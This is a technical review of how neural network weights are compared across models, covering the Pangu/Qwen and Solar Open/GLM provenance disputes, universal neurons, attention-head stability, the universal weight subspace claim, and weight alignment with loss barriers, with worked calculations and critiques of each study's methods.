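Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. The lab said it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, and described Pangu as the first large model built only on Huawei's own Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025).

The accusation also cited a Qwen team copyright notice in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which Huawei didn't dispute, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

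An average of 0.927 is unusually high for models from different companies and is a good reason to investigate, but on its own it doesn't establish that Huawei copied the weights. The comparison group had only 12 models, some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, and nobody had measured how often the method is wrong. The four correlations also aren't independent evidence, because the matrices in a layer are trained together.

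Both companies have published their weights, so the weight vectors could be compared directly, but Yoon and colleagues did not report such a comparison. If the attention matrices have compatible shapes, cosine similarities far above chance would have been much stronger evidence of a shared origin than similar standard deviations. Low similarities would have been harder to interpret, because Huawei's technical report describes training on 13 trillion tokens, which could have greatly changed any inherited weights.

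### Solar Open and GLM

A second dispute concerned Solar Open 100B, an open model from the South Korean company Upstage. The company developed it for a government project to build independent national models and said it had trained the model from scratch, according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another start-up, Sionic AI, claimed on GitHub that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He made the claim shortly before the government was due to eliminate one of the project's five teams.

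The claim rested on normalisation weights, the learned gains described earlier. KoreaTechDesk reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' weights, while Sionic AI's repository gives 0.99. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation at a verification meeting in Seoul. Digital Today reported that Upstage also acknowledged using parts of an open-source codebase in its inference code, the software that runs the model, and corrected the licence notice.

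Sionic AI later revised its argument in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which explains that normalisation weights are mostly positive and similar in value. This inflates their cosine similarity, so a value of 0.99 is weak evidence of a shared origin without a comparison with other pairs of models.

For example, the vectors (0.9, 1.1, 1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9, 1, 1) have a dot product of 3.98 and each has a squared length of 4.02, so their cosine is 0.99. But where one is above the average of 1, the other is below it. Subtracting that average from every entry leaves (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), whose cosine is −1.

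For two long, unrelated vectors whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation s, the cosine is approximately

cos ≈ μ² / (μ² + s²)

If the standard deviation of their entries is 10% of the mean, unrelated vectors have a cosine of 0.99. At 18% the cosine is 0.969, close to the reported 96.8%. Even vectors of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of 0.75. Unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles only when their entries average about zero, as they do in most weight matrices.

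The reported cosines are therefore no evidence that Solar Open derives from GLM, but they don't show that the models are independent either. Subtracting the mean from each vector would remove most of the inflation. One could also adapt the shuffling test of Zhu and colleagues, since the coordinates of the residual stream, like neurons, have no natural order before training. Shuffling the coordinates of one model's normalisation weights many times, and recomputing the cosine each time, gives a chance level for that pair. If the models are independent, the original cosine should be typical of the shuffled ones, even if all of them are close to 1.

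## Models trained from different random starting points

Two independently trained models have their neurons in unrelated orders. They may contain much the same neurons in different positions, or have hardly any in common. Neither model started from the other's weights, so any similarity must come from what their training shared, such as the data or the architecture.

### Neurons that activate on the same inputs

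Gurnee and colleagues searched for shared neurons in five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random seeds. They correlated the activations of each of the first model's 98,304 neurons with those of every neuron in the other four models, about 39 billion pairs in all, over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they kept the best match in each of the other four models.

As a baseline, they multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, and again looked for the best match. A neuron's excess correlation is

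excess = average over the four models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

If a neuron's best correlations are 0.85, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.81 (average 0.81), and the best mixtures reach 0.25, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.25 (average 0.24), the excess is 0.81 − 0.24 = 0.57.

The baseline helps distinguish layers whose individual neurons match from layers that carry the same information but divide it among their neurons differently. In the second case, random mixtures of neurons would match about as well as individual neurons do. They would do much worse if individual neurons matched. For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 equally active, uncorrelated neurons, and one is an exact copy of a neuron in the other layer. The copy has a correlation of 1 with that neuron, while the best of 4,096 random mixtures reaches only about 0.06.

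Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. They do not claim a principled basis for this threshold. They repeated the experiment with GPT2-small and Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another family. The last column of the table below is calculated from the models' dimensions.

| Model | Neurons | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
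| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,200 |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

For GPT2-medium, the paper also gives an exact count of 1,253 universal neurons, or 1.27% of the total. The difference from its other figure is too small to matter. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised that GPT2-small has both a larger number and a larger share of universal neurons than GPT2-medium. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Pythia-160M is as small and has far fewer.

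A neuron that has a good match in one of the other models usually has one in all of them. Among universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by 0.105 on average. The average difference for all neurons was 0.049, but this is less informative because a neuron that matches badly everywhere also has a small difference. The best match tended to be in a layer at the same depth.

These percentages come from models with identical architecture and data, so models that differ in more than their seeds would probably share fewer neurons. But matching single neurons underestimates what two models have in common. If one model detects medical text with one neuron and another uses a combination of three, none of the three may correlate strongly with the first model's neuron.

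### The weights of universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues searched for universal neurons using only activations, then examined the weights, ranking each universal neuron against the other neurons in its layer. Universal neurons typically had long input and output weight vectors, measured by the sum of their squared lengths. Weight decay shrinks weights during training, so a neuron's weights normally stay large only if the neuron helps the model's predictions.

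Universal neurons also had strongly negative input biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its input vector matches the residual stream well, and these neurons were inactive on most tokens and very active on a few. Gurnee and colleagues expect this pattern from neurons that respond to a single feature of the text. For other neurons, the inputs to the activation function were roughly normally distributed.

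Part of this contrast may come from how the neurons were selected. A mixture of thousands of neurons has roughly bell-shaped activations, which cannot correlate strongly with a neuron that is nearly always off. The baseline may therefore be lower for such neurons, which would raise their excess correlation. Comparing the raw correlations of rarely active and frequently active neurons would show how large this effect is.

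High correlation also doesn't show that two neurons have similar weight vectors, because the models have different residual stream coordinates and their earlier layers may compute the same feature in different ways.

### When universal neurons appear

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 small models through training. They computed excess correlations on 5 million tokens at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 (25%, 50% and 75% of training). The table gives the percentage of universal neurons at three thresholds.

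| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 removes almost four fifths of the universal neurons, so the number depends heavily on the threshold. The share of universal neurons grows similarly over time at all three thresholds. At 0.5, the share at the first checkpoint is already 83% of the share at the last, so most of the growth happened before the first checkpoint. Finding out when it began would require earlier checkpoints.

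The 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2-small, even though training was not yet complete. One likely reason is that Nandan and colleagues compared the first model with each of the others separately and averaged the percentages, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess correlations before applying the threshold. For example, a neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 has an average of 0.475, so it isn't universal by the original definition, but it counts in two of the four separate comparisons.

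More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and over 90% were in layers 10 and 11. If universality at one checkpoint were unrelated to universality at the next, the figure would be about 6%. High persistence is unsurprising, however, because training continues from the earlier checkpoint and neurons keep their positions. The variation with depth is more interesting, with persistence lowest in layers 2 to 5.

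Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and found that the model's predictions changed substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. They report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons had little effect. This is hard to believe, since it would mean that GPT-2 barely needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, and the paper gives no explanation. Even a smaller difference between the two groups could be due to the universal neurons' longer weight vectors. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons with similar weight lengths.

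### Attention heads in retrained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did a similar study of attention heads with many more models. They trained 26 variants of GPT-like models, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. Half used the Adam optimizer and half used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. They trained 50 copies of each variant from different seeds, except for the two 12-layer variants, which had 5 copies each, for a total of 1,210 models.

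The researchers compared attention maps rather than weights. For each head in one model, they computed the cosine similarity between its map and that of every head in the same layer of another model, averaged it over 100 prompts, and kept the highest average. They defined the head's stability as the mean of these best matches across all the other models trained from different starting points. This method doesn't require aligning the models' internal coordinates, because the rows and columns of an attention map correspond to the tokens of the prompt.

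In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The first and last layers were generally more stable than the middle ones, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. When heads could match heads in any layer, most still matched heads at a similar depth, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out across layers.

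It is difficult to judge a stability of 0.70 without a chance level, and attention maps have a high one. All their entries are positive or zero, every row adds up to one, and the first token can only attend to itself. Take a head that always attends to the first token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. The cosine between their maps on a prompt of n tokens is

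cos = √((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens. The formula suggests that some of this fall would occur even if the heads in different copies were unrelated.

The high stability of the outer layers may have a similar explanation. Bali and colleagues found that heads within each of these layers resembled one another, while heads in the middle layers were more distinct. If all the heads in a layer have similar maps, any of them will have a good match in another copy. To test whether a particular head recurs, one could subtract its average similarity to the other copy's heads from its similarity to its best match.

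Layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. Bali and colleagues therefore expected weight decay to help, and stability did rise with AdamW in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers. Prediction error hardly changed. However, smaller query and key weights bring the attention scores closer together, which flattens the attention maps, and flat maps resemble one another whatever the heads do. Measuring the sharpness of the maps would help separate this effect from real convergence. The size of the QK product would also be a better measure than the size of the query matrix, because rescaling inside the head doesn't affect it.

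Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but the two results are not directly comparable. They measured the stream's stability with CKA and the heads' stability with the cosine of attention maps, and these measures have different chance levels. If each of the 100 prompts supplied one row of activations, the formula for ordinary linear CKA would give unrelated streams of width 768 a score of about 0.88.

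They also removed heads one at a time to see how much each contributed. In later layers, less stable heads tended to be more important relative to the others in their layer, but the correlations were small and noisy.

### Using the vocabulary as common coordinates

Two models with the same vocabulary have a natural reference point for comparing weights. Token 500 is the same word in both, even though its embedding is different. One can therefore describe a neuron by its effect on each token rather than by its coordinates in the residual stream. Let V be the matrix that produces the final predictions, with one row per token. Then

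pⱼ = V Dⱼ

is a list of numbers showing how much neuron j's output vector directly raises or lowers each token's score, before the final normalisation. Rotating the stream turns V into VΩᵀ and Dⱼ into ΩDⱼ, so the rotation cancels out.

For example, suppose a model of width 2 represents "cat", "dog" and "red" in V by (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and a neuron has the output vector (2, 0). The neuron's effects on the three tokens are 2, 1.6 and 0. A second model has the same weights rotated by 90 degrees, so the token vectors are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), and the output vector is (0, 2). The cosine between the two output vectors is 0, but the effects on the tokens are again 2, 1.6 and 0. The method also works for models of different widths, because the lists of effects have one entry per token.

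The same idea applies to attention heads. With E as the embedding table, the product

V (W_O W_V) Eᵀ

shows how attending to each token would directly change the score of every other token. The maps inside the head cancel, as does any rotation of the stream. In a successor head, which continues sequences such as days of the week, one would expect a high entry for "Tuesday" when the head attends to "Monday". Gurnee and colleagues cite successor heads as a type that recurs in language models, along with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever came after it.

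HuRef, the fingerprint described earlier, uses a related product of the query and key matrices and gave independent models scores close to zero. Expressing weights in terms of tokens therefore lets us compare independent models, even if they turn out not to be similar. HuRef compares whole products in a fixed order, so it could miss individual heads that match.

#### Roles that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues used the vocabulary to identify what neurons do from their weights. They computed the cosine between each neuron's output vector and every token's vector in V, then the kurtosis of these cosines, which measures how extreme the largest values are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron in a model of width 768 has a cosine of 0.3 with 100 of 50,000 tokens and random cosines with the rest, those 100 tokens raise the kurtosis to about 9.7.

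Universal neurons had high kurtosis compared with other neurons in their layer. Many neurons in the later layers promote a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. Others suppress such a set, and these tended to come in later layers than the promoting ones. One suppressing neuron makes the model less likely to predict whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

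A smaller group of neurons changes the model's confidence through the final normalisation, without favouring particular tokens. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, in a direction that V maps to zero. The stream's length rises to 14.1, so normalisation divides all the token scores by an extra factor of 1.41. If there were only two possible tokens and their scores originally differed by 4, the probability of the more likely one would fall from 98% to 94%.

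Other neurons switch attention heads off by making them attend to the first token, which reduces the size of the head's output. This can also be read from the weights. If a neuron adds Dⱼ to the stream at the current token, and x₁ is the stream at the first token, the head's score for the first token changes by

Dⱼᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x₁ / √k

multiplied by the neuron's activation and leaving normalisation aside. Function-preserving changes don't affect this quantity, so one can compute it in any model without aligning it to another.

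The roles of some universal neurons are easier to see from their activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that respond to a particular letter and to tokens beginning with it, to a comma in the previous token, to medical text, or to the token's position in the text.

#### Limits of the vocabulary comparison

Vocabulary comparisons work best in late layers, whose output reaches the predictions almost directly. A neuron in an early layer mostly affects later neurons and heads, so its most important effects may not appear in pⱼ. If the models use different tokenizers, the comparison can include only the tokens they share.

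If the vectors in V differ mainly along a few directions, such as one separating common words from rare ones, many unrelated neurons will have similar lists of effects by chance. To measure this chance level, one could apply the same random rotation to all the output vectors in one model, but not to its V, and recompute the best matches.

### Angles within a neuron

Another way to avoid the problem of coordinates is to compare a neuron's vectors with each other. A rotation of the stream turns the input and output vectors together, so the cosine between them stays the same:

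(ΩUⱼ)·(ΩDⱼ) = Uⱼ·Dⱼ

Rescaling a gated neuron by a negative factor reverses its up and output vectors together, so the cosine between them stays the same, but the cosine of each with the gate vector changes sign. As before, one has to fold in the normalisation gains before computing the cosines.

The survey by Gerstner and Schütze therefore compares independently trained models, even though it never matches neurons between them. All 12 models showed the change from positive to negative up–output cosines described earlier. The models come from six families, and models in the same family may share an ancestor, so they are closer to six independent examples than to 12. The result is still good evidence that gated models tend to develop early-layer neurons that strengthen the directions they respond to and late-layer neurons that weaken theirs.

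The recurring pattern is a property of whole layers. Two layers can have the same distribution of angles even if their neurons respond to different things. For example, a neuron that reinforces a direction for French text could have the same cosine as one that reinforces a direction for computer code. Angles can therefore show that models divide their neurons into similar types, but matching individual neurons across models requires the vocabulary, activations or an alignment.

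### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that networks with the same architecture converge to the same low-dimensional subspace of weights in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights and training data. They base this claim on more than 1,200 models and adapters.

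#### The method

In its simplest form, the method collects all the rows of a given layer's weight matrix from all the models. It subtracts the average row μ and uses principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the remaining variance. If U has these directions as its columns, each row w then becomes

w ≈ μ + UUᵀ(w − μ)

Kaushik and colleagues test the result by replacing a model's weights with these approximations and measuring its accuracy. For held-out tests, they compute U without that model.

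Their best-known result comes from an analysis of about 500 vision transformers (ViTs), which classify images by treating patches of an image as tokens. With 16 directions per layer, models included in the analysis were 94.1% accurate, compared with 94.4% for the originals. Five models outside the analysis were 87.8% accurate, compared with 91.3% for the originals. The analysis excluded the first and last layers because they vary with the task.

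#### Which models share an ancestor

The following table lists the main sets of models.

| Models | Number | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B | 500 | one base model |
| Vision transformers | about 500 | probably a few common checkpoints |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 50 | fine-tuned from a common base |
| GPT-2 | 177 | mostly fine-tuned |
| StyleGAN2 (image generators) | 20 | some separate, a few fine-tuned |
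| ResNet-50 (image classifiers) | 9 | separate |
| Geometry Distributions (3D shapes) | 20 | separate |

The introduction describes the ViT and LLaMA models as having different initializations, but the paper later calls the LLaMA models fine-tuned. The ViTs' names suggest that they were fine-tuned too. Many contain "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a widely used public checkpoint, and others contain "finetuned" or "transfer-learning". The GPT-2 set includes Chinese, Finnish and Persian models, which their developers may have trained from scratch, but the paper does not analyse these separately.

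All the large sets therefore consist mostly or entirely of models that inherited weights. Such models are expected to have similar weights, and the method does not remove the inherited part, because it subtracts a single average row rather than the base model's whole matrix. If fine-tuning changes each matrix by 5% at right angles to the original, the changes make up only about 0.25% of the sum of the squared weights. The 500 matrices in the analysis are then nearly identical, so a subspace that fits one will also fit the others.

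A result of 16 dimensions would still be remarkable, but it would be a result about a single model. ViT-base has a width of 768, and approximating every row of a 768 × 768 matrix with an average and 16 directions gives a matrix of rank at most 17. The natural control is to compute the subspace from one ViT and test how well it fits the others. If it fits them as well as the subspace from 500 models does, the result shows that the ancestor's weights are compressible, not that separate models converge.

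#### Why independent models would not fit

The ViT result is a reason to think the models share an ancestor. Stream coordinates have no natural order before training, so an independent model is equally likely to learn any ordering of them. On average, a fixed set of 16 directions would contain only about 16/768, or 2%, of the variance in such a model's rows. (The exception is the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which reordering doesn't change.) A network that kept so little of the variance in its weights could hardly retain 88% accuracy.

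Kaushik and colleagues give a theorem with conditions under which independently trained networks would learn nearby subspaces. One of its assumptions is that if two networks have similar subspaces in one layer, the inputs to the next layer also have similar covariances. Reordering neurons breaks this assumption. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated hidden neurons with variances 4 and 1, and a second network is identical except that the neurons are swapped. The first layer's subspace is the same in both networks because it lies in the input space, but the next layer's inputs have variances 4 and 1 in one network and 1 and 4 in the other. The theorem could apply only after the neurons were put in a common order.

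Kaushik and colleagues describe their theory as motivation and acknowledge that it does not show that a low-dimensional subspace exists. They also note that the link they prove between functions and weights assumes a shared set of pretrained weights. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they write that networks converge "regardless of initialization, task, or domain".

#### The language model results

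For the 500 Mistral adapters, most of the variance was in 16 or fewer directions, and the adapters still worked well after projection onto these directions, including on tasks left out of the analysis. But each adapter also has a rank of 16, as the models' names indicate. LoRA training normally starts with random numbers in the matrix A and zeros in B. If all 500 training runs used the same random seed, every adapter started with the same 16 rows in A, and these rows alone could produce the shared directions. The paper does not discuss this possibility. Analysing B separately from A would help test it, because B starts at zero.

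Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that A and B are not unique. For any invertible matrix R, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A gives the same update, since (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA. Their result therefore describes the stored factors. They suggest analysing the complete update instead, which would be a better test, although a common A would still affect it.

For the LLaMA models, they report that most eigenvalues were below 0.001 and conclude that most directions contribute very little. If these are shares of the total variance, as in the paper's other plots, most would be below 0.001 for any set of weights this size. The rows of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 dimensions, and no more than 1,000 directions can each have a share of 0.001 or more. Even if the variance were spread evenly, each direction's share would be only 0.00024. The steep drop at the start of the curve is better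 evidence of structure, but when models share a common ancestor, the drop could come from that base model.

#### The models trained from scratch

The nine ResNet-50 models are a better test of the hypothesis because they started from separate random weights and learned from different datasets, including photographs, medical scans and faces. Kaushik and colleagues reconstructed each of five models using directions from the other eight. The table shows the reconstructed models' average accuracy in percent for different amounts of retained variance. The original models averaged 81.00%.

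| Variance retained | Model included | Model left out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.71 | 56.69 |
| 70% | 71.56 | 69.97 |
| 80% | 78.26 | 77.91 |
| 90% | 80.45 | 80.41 |
| 95% | 80.85 | 80.85 |

Leaving a model out makes almost no difference once the subspace retains 80% of the variance, so these directions recur in independently trained networks. But each direction describes a kernel, the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides over an image, rather than a whole layer, because the analysis treats each kernel as a separate row. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, so there are at most nine directions. About two thirds of the convolutions in a standard ResNet-50 are 1 × 1, and for these a single direction reproduces every weight exactly.

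The result therefore shows that 3 × 3 kernels in different networks have similar spatial shapes. This is real convergence, and the comparison is fair because a kernel's top left corner means the same thing in every network. The pixel grid serves as a common coordinate system, much as the vocabulary does for language models. But the analysis doesn't test whether the networks combine their channels in similar ways, which would be closer to comparing neurons in a transformer. The same applies to the StyleGAN2 models, where the analysis also used 3 × 3 kernels.

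The Geometry Distributions models each learned a single 3D shape and have ordinary weight matrices, so a shared subspace would be more significant here. When the models were reconstructed with 95% of the variance, the average distance between the generated points and the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, and the results varied far more from model to model. The percentage of variance does not show how many directions were needed. If it took most of the available dimensions to reach 95%, the models may have had little in common.

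Kaushik and colleagues point out that these sets are small and that their own suitability scores for them are low, so a larger collection might give a better subspace. But more models would not solve the problem of coordinates. One could use the five GPT-2 models from different seeds to test directly whether language models share a subspace in their raw coordinates. One could compute the subspace from four of them, project the fifth onto it, and then repeat the projection with the fifth model's stream coordinates in a random order. If the two results are the same, the models share no such subspace, and any similarity between their weights can only appear after alignment.

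## Aligning and interpolating independently trained models

One can test whether two independently trained models are compatible by aligning their weights and then averaging them. Alignment brings one model's weights as close as possible to the other's through changes that preserve the model's function, such as reordering and rotation. If the averaged model predicts text about as well as the originals, their weights are compatible once aligned.

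Averaging the weights of two models without aligning them can fail even when the models compute the same function. Suppose a ReLU layer in model A has two neurons, one that reads and writes the direction (1, 0) and one that reads and writes (0, 1). Model B has the same neurons in the opposite order. Both layers turn the input (2, 0) into (2, 0). In the averaged layer, both neurons read and write (½, ½), so the same input becomes (1, 1). If B's neurons are first reordered to match A's, the averaged layer is the same as A's.

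### The loss barrier

The loss barrier measures how much worse the blends are than the original models. Let L be the prediction loss, and let λ be the share of A in the blend. Then

barrier = maximum over λ of [L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − λL(A) − (1 − λ)L(B)]

For example, suppose A has a loss of 3.0 and B has a loss of 3.2. The expected loss halfway between them is 3.1. If the equal blend has a loss of 3.5 and no other blend exceeds its expected loss by more, the barrier is 0.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this blend's perplexity is about 1.5 times the perplexity at a loss of 3.1. Two models with a barrier close to zero are called linearly mode connected.

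Li and Shen use a slightly different formula, which subtracts the two original models' average loss from the highest loss on the path. The two formulas give similar results when the original models have similar losses.

### Weight matching

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced weight matching in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which considered only the reordering of neurons. According to *BUMP* (2026), their blends worked only in networks that used LayerNorm and were 16 to 32 times as wide as the baseline. Theus and colleagues adapted the procedure to transformers, and Li and Shen extended it. It needs no text and has these steps:

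1. Absorb the normalisation gains into the neighbouring matrices, so that any rotation of the residual stream is allowed.
2. Find the rotation Ω that brings B's stream coordinates closest to A's.
3. Within each layer, pair the heads of A and B by the distance between their QK products plus the distance between their OV products.
4. Inside each pair of heads, find the maps that bring the stored matrices closest together.
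5. Within each layer, pair the neurons by the similarity of their vectors.
6. Repeat from step 2, using the new pairs.

For step 2, let R_A and R_B be tables with one row for each vector that reads from or writes to the stream. The rotation should make ‖R_A − R_BΩᵀ‖ as small as possible, and the singular value decomposition gives the exact answer:

R_Aᵀ R_B = PΣQᵀ,  Ω = PQᵀ

This formula recovers the rotation exactly in the earlier example, where the second model's vectors for "cat", "dog" and "red" were turned by 90 degrees. Token embeddings are a natural starting point because their rows already correspond if the models share a vocabulary. The rows for neurons don't correspond until step 5 has paired them, so the procedure repeats.

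For step 5, the score for pairing neuron i in A with neuron j in B is

Sᵢⱼ = Uᵢᴬ·(ΩUⱼᴮ) + Dᵢᴬ·(ΩDⱼᴮ)

An assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Unlike DOCS, this score compares complete neurons. It uses dot products instead of cosines, so longer vectors have more influence.

Theus and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on small image-recognition transformers. When they allowed rotations of the stream, the barrier fell for about five rounds and then levelled off. When they allowed only reorderings of the stream's coordinates, further rounds brought no significant improvement.

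### Learned matching

Weight matching makes the two models' weights similar without measuring the loss of the blended model. Learned matching, which Theus and colleagues introduced for transformers, trains the transformation to lower that loss. It starts from the weight matching solution, blends the models with a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, measures the blend's loss on training data, and updates the transformation. Apart from the transformation, the weights of the two original models stay fixed.

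They trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Each had six layers and a width of 512. They also trained image models from four random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. These are the barriers:

| Method | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 4.35 | 1.69 |
| Matching by activations | 4.04 | 1.27 |
| Weight matching | 1.57 | 0.36 |
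| Learned, with stream coordinates only reordered | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Learned, with the stream rotated | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Only the image models reached a zero barrier. For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 still means a perplexity about 1.5 times as high as expected. The rotation matters for the language models, since learned matching without it did no better than weight matching.

Theus and colleagues found that the training left the pairings of neurons and heads essentially the same as in weight matching, and that most of the improvement came from adjusting the rotation. They call the adjustments minor because most of the angles were below 45 degrees. But if the angles were spread evenly up to 45 degrees, a typical vector's cosine with its old direction would be about 0.90, which is a noticeable change for every vector in the model.

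### Larger language models

Li and Shen apply learned matching to public models with up to 7 billion parameters. They train a transformation for each of the two models and draw λ from the whole range between 0 and 1. They keep the pairings of neurons and heads from weight matching and train only the rotation and scale of the stream and the maps inside the heads. They train a freely adjustable matrix and compute the rotation from it with a formula that always gives a rotation.

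Li and Shen prove that a single transformation can always replace the two and give blends that compute the same functions, so transforming both models doesn't make any new blends possible. The second transformation only makes good blends easier to find. For Pythia-160M, it lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

The table shows barriers on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Li and Shen don't report weight matching alone for the last three pairs.

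| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| HuggingFaceFW 1.8B | 7.50 | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Without alignment, the equal blend of the two Pythia-160M models has a perplexity of about 36,000, not much better than guessing evenly among the models' roughly 50,000 tokens. Weight matching hardly helps, and it raises the barrier for the 410M and 1B models. After learned matching, the worst Pythia-160M blend has a perplexity of 82, compared with 71 and 65 for the original models. Li and Shen describe this barrier as near zero. The OLMo barrier is much larger, with a perplexity of 52 for the equal blend and 11 and 12 for the original models.

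#### How the models in each pair differ

The models in each of these pairs differ in more than their random seed. In each Pythia pair, EleutherAI trained one model on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version of the Pile without duplicates. The HuggingFaceFW models differ more, since one was trained on the Pile and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. The OLMo pair is OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-Twin-2T.

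Li and Shen call the models independently trained but don't give their seeds. Two runs with the same seed and settings can start from the same random weights, and the experiment would then provide little evidence about models with different starting weights. EleutherAI has published Pythia's initial weights, so anyone can check whether the starting weights match by comparing the two initial-weight files for each size.

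#### Training on WikiText

The barriers also look lower because Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText. The two Pythia-160M models have perplexities of 71 and 65, but blends with 90% of one model and 10% of the other reach 45 and 48. A blend would not normally be so much better than both models. The transformations can't change the original models' predictions, but they can change those of every blend. For Pythia-160M they have up to about 1.5 million free parameters, so training them probably adapts the blends to WikiText, much as fine-tuning would.

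This adaptation hides part of the barrier. The barrier for Pythia-160M is about 0.57 rather than 0.18 when measured from the two 90% blends instead of the original models. For Pythia-70M, the reported barrier of 0.06 becomes 0.45. A fairer comparison would first fine-tune both original models on WikiText for the same number of steps.

Other tests also show that the blends lose abilities. Li and Shen measured percentage accuracy on PIQA, which has two choices per question, and on the science questions of SciQ and ARC-Easy, which usually have four.

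| Model | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, original | 70.95 | 83.90 | 56.73 |
| Blend without alignment | 54.35 | 35.50 | 29.08 |
| Blend with learned matching | 56.42 | 64.40 | 37.16 |

On SciQ, the aligned blend keeps more than half of the original model's advantage over guessing, but on PIQA it is only two points better than the unaligned blend. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not guarantee good performance elsewhere, and suggest that training the transformations on more text might help.

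#### The maps inside the heads

Li and Shen also found that removing the maps for the value and output matrices from the transformation raised the Pythia-160M barrier from 0.18 to 0.37, while removing the maps for the query and key matrices made no difference. The query and key maps may matter less because Pythia uses rotary position encoding in part of each head, which restricts them. Tran and colleagues likewise report that whether independently trained transformers are linearly connected depends strongly on how they encode position.

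### Reordering coordinates and flipping signs

A general rotation of the residual stream mixes all its coordinates, so coordinate 17 of one model no longer corresponds to any single coordinate of the other. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) studied coordinate changes that keep individual coordinates intact and don't require absorbing the normalisation gains first.

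With RMSNorm, one can reorder the residual stream's coordinates and flip the sign of any of them. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their own signs. With LayerNorm, one can reorder the coordinates but can only flip all the signs together, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. For example, it centres (3, 1) to (1, −1). Flipping the second sign first gives (3, −1), which LayerNorm centres to (2, −2) instead of the required (1, 1). RMSNorm only divides by the vector's size, which is the same for (3, 1) and (3, −1).

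Other rotations fail because a normalisation layer stores only one gain per coordinate. Suppose two coordinates have gains of 2 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same operation requires the matrix

Ω diag(2, 1) Ωᵀ = [1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5]

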